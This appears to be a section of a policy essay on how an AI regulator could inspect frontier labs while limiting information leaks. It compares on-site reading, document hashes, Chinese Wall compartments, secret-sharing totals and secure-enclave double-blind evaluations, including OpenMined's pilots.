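### Reading documents at the lab

An inspector can read the file at the lab, on a computer the lab provides, then question the staff and leave with a short written finding. The lab doesn't have to send a copy anywhere. METR's employees at Anthropic already work on the company's hardware.

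Having inspectors take notes instead of keeping files removes most of the risk from duplication, but not necessarily the risk from comparison. Suppose the notes on each of the five labs are worth a tenth as much as that lab's file, but a thief who stole all the notes could still make the whole comparison. In the earlier example, the expected loss from second copies would fall from 0.225 to about 0.02, while the loss from comparison would stay at 0.25. The regulator would then add about 0.27 to the expected loss instead of 0.475. To reduce that further, inspectors would have to omit research plans and other material that is valuable in combination from their notes.

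The method is slow. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) lists access to a secure building among the requirements that make outside research on AI systems hard to expand. That matters less to a regulator with five labs to visit than to hundreds of academics. A bigger problem is that the lab controls the document. It can see which pages worried the inspector, and it could change them after the visit and deny having done so.

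### Fingerprints for documents

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, would expose such a change. A standard formula called SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to find a second file that produces the same string.

Suppose Alder, one of the five hypothetical labs, has finished a safety case. It adds a long random number to the end of the document, calculates the fingerprint of both together, and sends the fingerprint to the regulator, which records the date. The document and the random number stay at Alder. If an accident happens a year later, the regulator can demand to see both and calculate the fingerprint again. If the two fingerprints match, Alder has not changed the safety case since it sent the first one.

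The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a thief who stole the fingerprint of a note containing only a release date could calculate the fingerprints of all 730 dates in the next two years and see which one matched.

The regulator should accept only one fingerprint for each document. Otherwise a lab could deposit fingerprints of both a cautious and an optimistic safety case, then produce whichever suited it later. The law would also have to make the lab keep the original, as California does for documents with blacked-out passages, and penalise a lab that claimed to have lost it.

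A document's cryptographic fingerprint costs almost nothing to keep, and neither a thief nor an analyst can use it to learn what the document says. A matching fingerprint also doesn't show that the document was ever true, so fingerprints work best as a supplement to visits. The inspector reads the safety case, checks its fingerprint and leaves without a copy. If the lab later produces a safety case, the regulator can use the fingerprint to prove whether it is the one the inspector read.

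### The Chinese Wall rule

The regulator will have to keep some documents, but it can divide them into groups and open each group only to certain staff. This would be a change for CAISI, whose agreements let evaluators from several government agencies take part in tests (Edwards 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

The best-known rule for compartments comes from a 1989 paper by David Brewer and Michael Nash, *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*. Financial firms use "Chinese wall" to mean a barrier between staff who advise rival clients. Brewer and Nash sort documents by company and group competing companies together. At first an analyst may open any company's file. After that, she can open more of that company's documents, or those of a company in a different group, but never those of its competitors.

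Barring analysts from reading two competitors' files isn't quite enough, because analysts can also write. Suppose one analyst reads Alder's file and a chip supplier's, while a colleague reads Birch's file and the same supplier's. Neither has broken the rule, but if the first analyst copies something about Alder into the supplier's file, Birch's analyst can read it. Brewer and Nash therefore also stop analysts from writing in one company's file if they can read another company's information in its original form.

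The rule limits what a thief can get from a single account. Someone who took over the account of the analyst who covers Alder would get Alder's file but not the other four. The rule wouldn't help against a thief with administrator rights like those the OCC's intruders had, unless the regulator also encrypted each compartment separately. It also takes more staff, because five competing labs need at least five analysts, and nobody who has worked on Alder can later fill in for the analyst who covers Birch.

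The rule's larger drawback is that it forbids comparing labs, which is the reason to have a single regulator. No one would notice that the five labs had all failed with the same research method, because each analyst would know about only one of the failures.

Brewer and Nash let anyone read sanitised information, which is disguised so that readers can't tell which company it came from. Each of the five analysts could write a sanitised summary, such as "This lab tried to make a model keep learning after release, and gave up after a hardware fault." A sixth analyst who hadn't opened any lab's file could read all five summaries and notice the pattern.

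This restores only part of what the rule takes away. One lab among five is hard to disguise, especially if a newspaper has already reported that Alder's lead researcher left. The analysts must also decide what to leave out before anyone has seen the pattern. If four analysts had summarised the accidents of 2026 and removed the testing company's name as an identifying detail, the sixth analyst would have read about four seemingly unrelated misconfigurations.

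The summaries would also be worth stealing. A thief who wants to know whether the research method works would learn as much from five failures whether or not the labs are named. For that kind of secret, the summaries need as much protection as the original files.

### A total without the numbers behind it

Sometimes a regulator needs only a total. Suppose Alder had 4 security incidents last year, Birch had 7 and Cedar had 2, and none wants to reveal its figure to anyone else. They can calculate the total using a technique called secret sharing.

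Each lab splits its count into three shares between 0 and 99. It picks the first two at random, then chooses the third so that the last two digits of the sum are its count. Alder's count is 4, for example, and its shares are 61, 27 and 16, which add up to 104. Alder keeps the first share, sends the second to Birch and sends the third to Cedar. The other labs do the same.

| Lab | Incidents | Share for Alder | Share for Birch | Share for Cedar |
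|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4 | 61 | 27 | 16 |
| Birch | 7 | 35 | 90 | 82 |
| Cedar | 2 | 48 | 5 | 49 |
| Last two digits of the column's sum | | 44 | 22 | 47 |

Each lab adds up the shares in its column and sends the regulator only the last two digits of the sum. The regulator adds 44, 22 and 47 to get 113, and the last two digits, 13, are the true total. With larger counts, the labs would use more digits. Birch has seen one of Alder's shares, 27, but that share was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever Alder's count was. The regulator can learn only the total from the three column sums, so a thief who broke into the regulator would learn only that the three labs had 13 incidents between them.

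This method wouldn't keep two labs' counts private from each other if they learned the total. The total for Alder and Birch is 11, so each could subtract its own count to find the other's. No way of splitting the numbers can prevent this, because each lab needs only the total and its own count. With three labs, two that learned the total could still pool their counts to find the third's.

A regulator could use private totals to check Irregular's claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations went wrong. The labs could calculate two private totals, one of the simulations Irregular ran on their models and one of those that went wrong. The regulator could then divide the second by the first without learning how any single lab's models behaved.

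But the regulator can't tell from a total of 13 which lab to inspect. If Cedar had reported 0 instead of 2, the total would have been 11, and nobody could have told that it was wrong or which lab's number had caused the error. The regulator also has to know in advance what to ask. It can use a total to find out how many labs had trouble with Irregular only if someone already suspects Irregular.

### Tests inside a protected computer

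Totals are easy to calculate from shares, but running an AI model this way would be extremely slow. A secure enclave is more practical. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes it as a protected part of a computer's processor and memory that the rest of the machine can't read, even if someone has taken over the operating system. Google already uses enclaves to calculate private statistics about AI systems in its Pixel Recorder app.

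Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two organisations can use an enclave to test a model when neither trusts the other with its material. With a lab and a regulator, it would go roughly like this:

1. They agree on a test. Each can give the other a dummy version of its material so that both can write code that fits.
2. One of them rents a suitable machine from a cloud company and starts the enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
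3. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave. Each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expected.
4. The lab uploads its model and the regulator uploads its questions, both over encrypted connections. Nothing runs until both have approved the code.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it, and shuts down.

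The signature is hard to forge because the manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. While the enclave runs, the chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key. The cloud company and the chip's manufacturer would have to work together to read the data, unless someone found a flaw in the hardware or software. People have found such flaws in earlier enclaves, including ways to extract data by observing a chip's behaviour or disturbing it.

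A fingerprint only helps if the parties know what software it belongs to. Ideally, anyone could rebuild the program from its public source code and get the same fingerprint. But a lab may not want to show the regulator the code that runs its model. Trask and colleagues propose that the lab hide the sensitive lines, and that a program confirm those lines use only operations from an approved list. The list could include adding two tables of numbers, but not sending data over the internet.

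When a regulator tests models over a connection, the weights already stay at the lab, so the main advantage of an enclave is that the lab can't see the questions. Enclaves would matter more for tests that need the weights, such as examining what happens inside a model as it answers. If such tests worked in an enclave, there would be less reason for a law like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill to give a department its own copies of the weights.

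### What OpenMined has tested

The non-profit OpenMined makes PySyft, free software for running approved code on data that the researcher can't see. In 2024, it ran its first enclave test of a language model with Anthropic and Britain's AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used stand-ins for the real secrets. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test data were five rows from a public set of biology questions.

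The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. Most of the remaining time was spent creating the test together and approving it. That is quick for a government and a company, but they had little to argue about because nothing involved was secret. The pilot also left the model's design visible to the researcher. The team warned that tests on many chips at once might leak information through the timing of messages between the chips.

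The second test used real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that outsiders had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used questions about dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own questions about harmful content in the local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers.

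The second of those claims depends partly on trusting Google. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues disclose that removing all of Google's private code from the enclave would have taken too much engineering, so nobody could inspect all of it or check it against an approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google also owned the cloud service, and its systems signed and verified the software's fingerprint. Outsiders couldn't fully rebuild the operating system to check it.

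The paper gives no scores and describes no attempt to break into the enclave, and every organisation among its authors took part in the test. It is good evidence that a company and an outside tester can agree to such an arrangement, but weaker evidence that it would withstand a determined spy. The test also used Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The largest models need many chips working together, which is the situation that worried the 2024 team.

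Independent review would take time. NCC Group (2025) used ten consultants and 100 person-days to review Private AI Compute, a different Google service built on similar protections, and the review did not cover the underlying enclave platform. A regulator might have to pay for a similar review for each lab and repeat part of it whenever the software changed.

CAISI has fewer results so far. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), released on 27 March, announces joint research into tests where the model, the data or the questions have to stay confidential. It describes aims but no results. CAISI stopped publishing its assessments three months later, so the public might not hear about a successful test.

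An enclave also can't make a lab take part. Beers and Toner point out that in OpenMined's early projects, the company that owned the system could refuse any question. They suggest that a law could require companies to allow important research, and argue that companies can no longer use secrecy as a conclusive excuse. The second claim seems too strong, since the only enclave test of a language model they could cite used GPT-2. Their research centre at Georgetown University was also one of OpenMined's early funders. Even a lab that agreed to a test could upload a safer model than the one it sells. The signed fingerprint only proves which software ran, so the regulator would need some other way to match the tested model to the one customers use.

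Nobody has yet published a test of an enclave on the files themselves, but the steps would be similar. Each of the five labs could upload its list of suppliers, and an approved program could release only the names that appear on at least three lists. The regulator would learn about shared suppliers without receiving any lab's list. It would still need to protect those names carefully, because an attacker looking for a way into several labs would want them.

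### What each method preserves

The table shows how far each method, used alone, would preserve the five benefits of having one body see every lab.

| Method | Comparing models | Spotting a repeated failure | Checking a lab's claims | Warning every lab | Improving the weakest lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reports with deletion dates | Yes, if the regulator keeps the scores | Yes, if reports name suppliers | Rarely | Yes | No |
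| Reading at the lab | No | Only from inspectors' notes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Document fingerprints | No | No | Only that a document hasn't changed | No | No |
| Chinese Wall with sanitised summaries | Partly | Partly | One lab at a time | Yes | One lab at a time |
| Private totals | No | Only if the regulator asks the right question | Only rates across all labs | Only that a problem exists | No |
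| Protected computing | Yes | Possible, but untested | Only claims that a test can settle | Yes, about faults the tests find | No |
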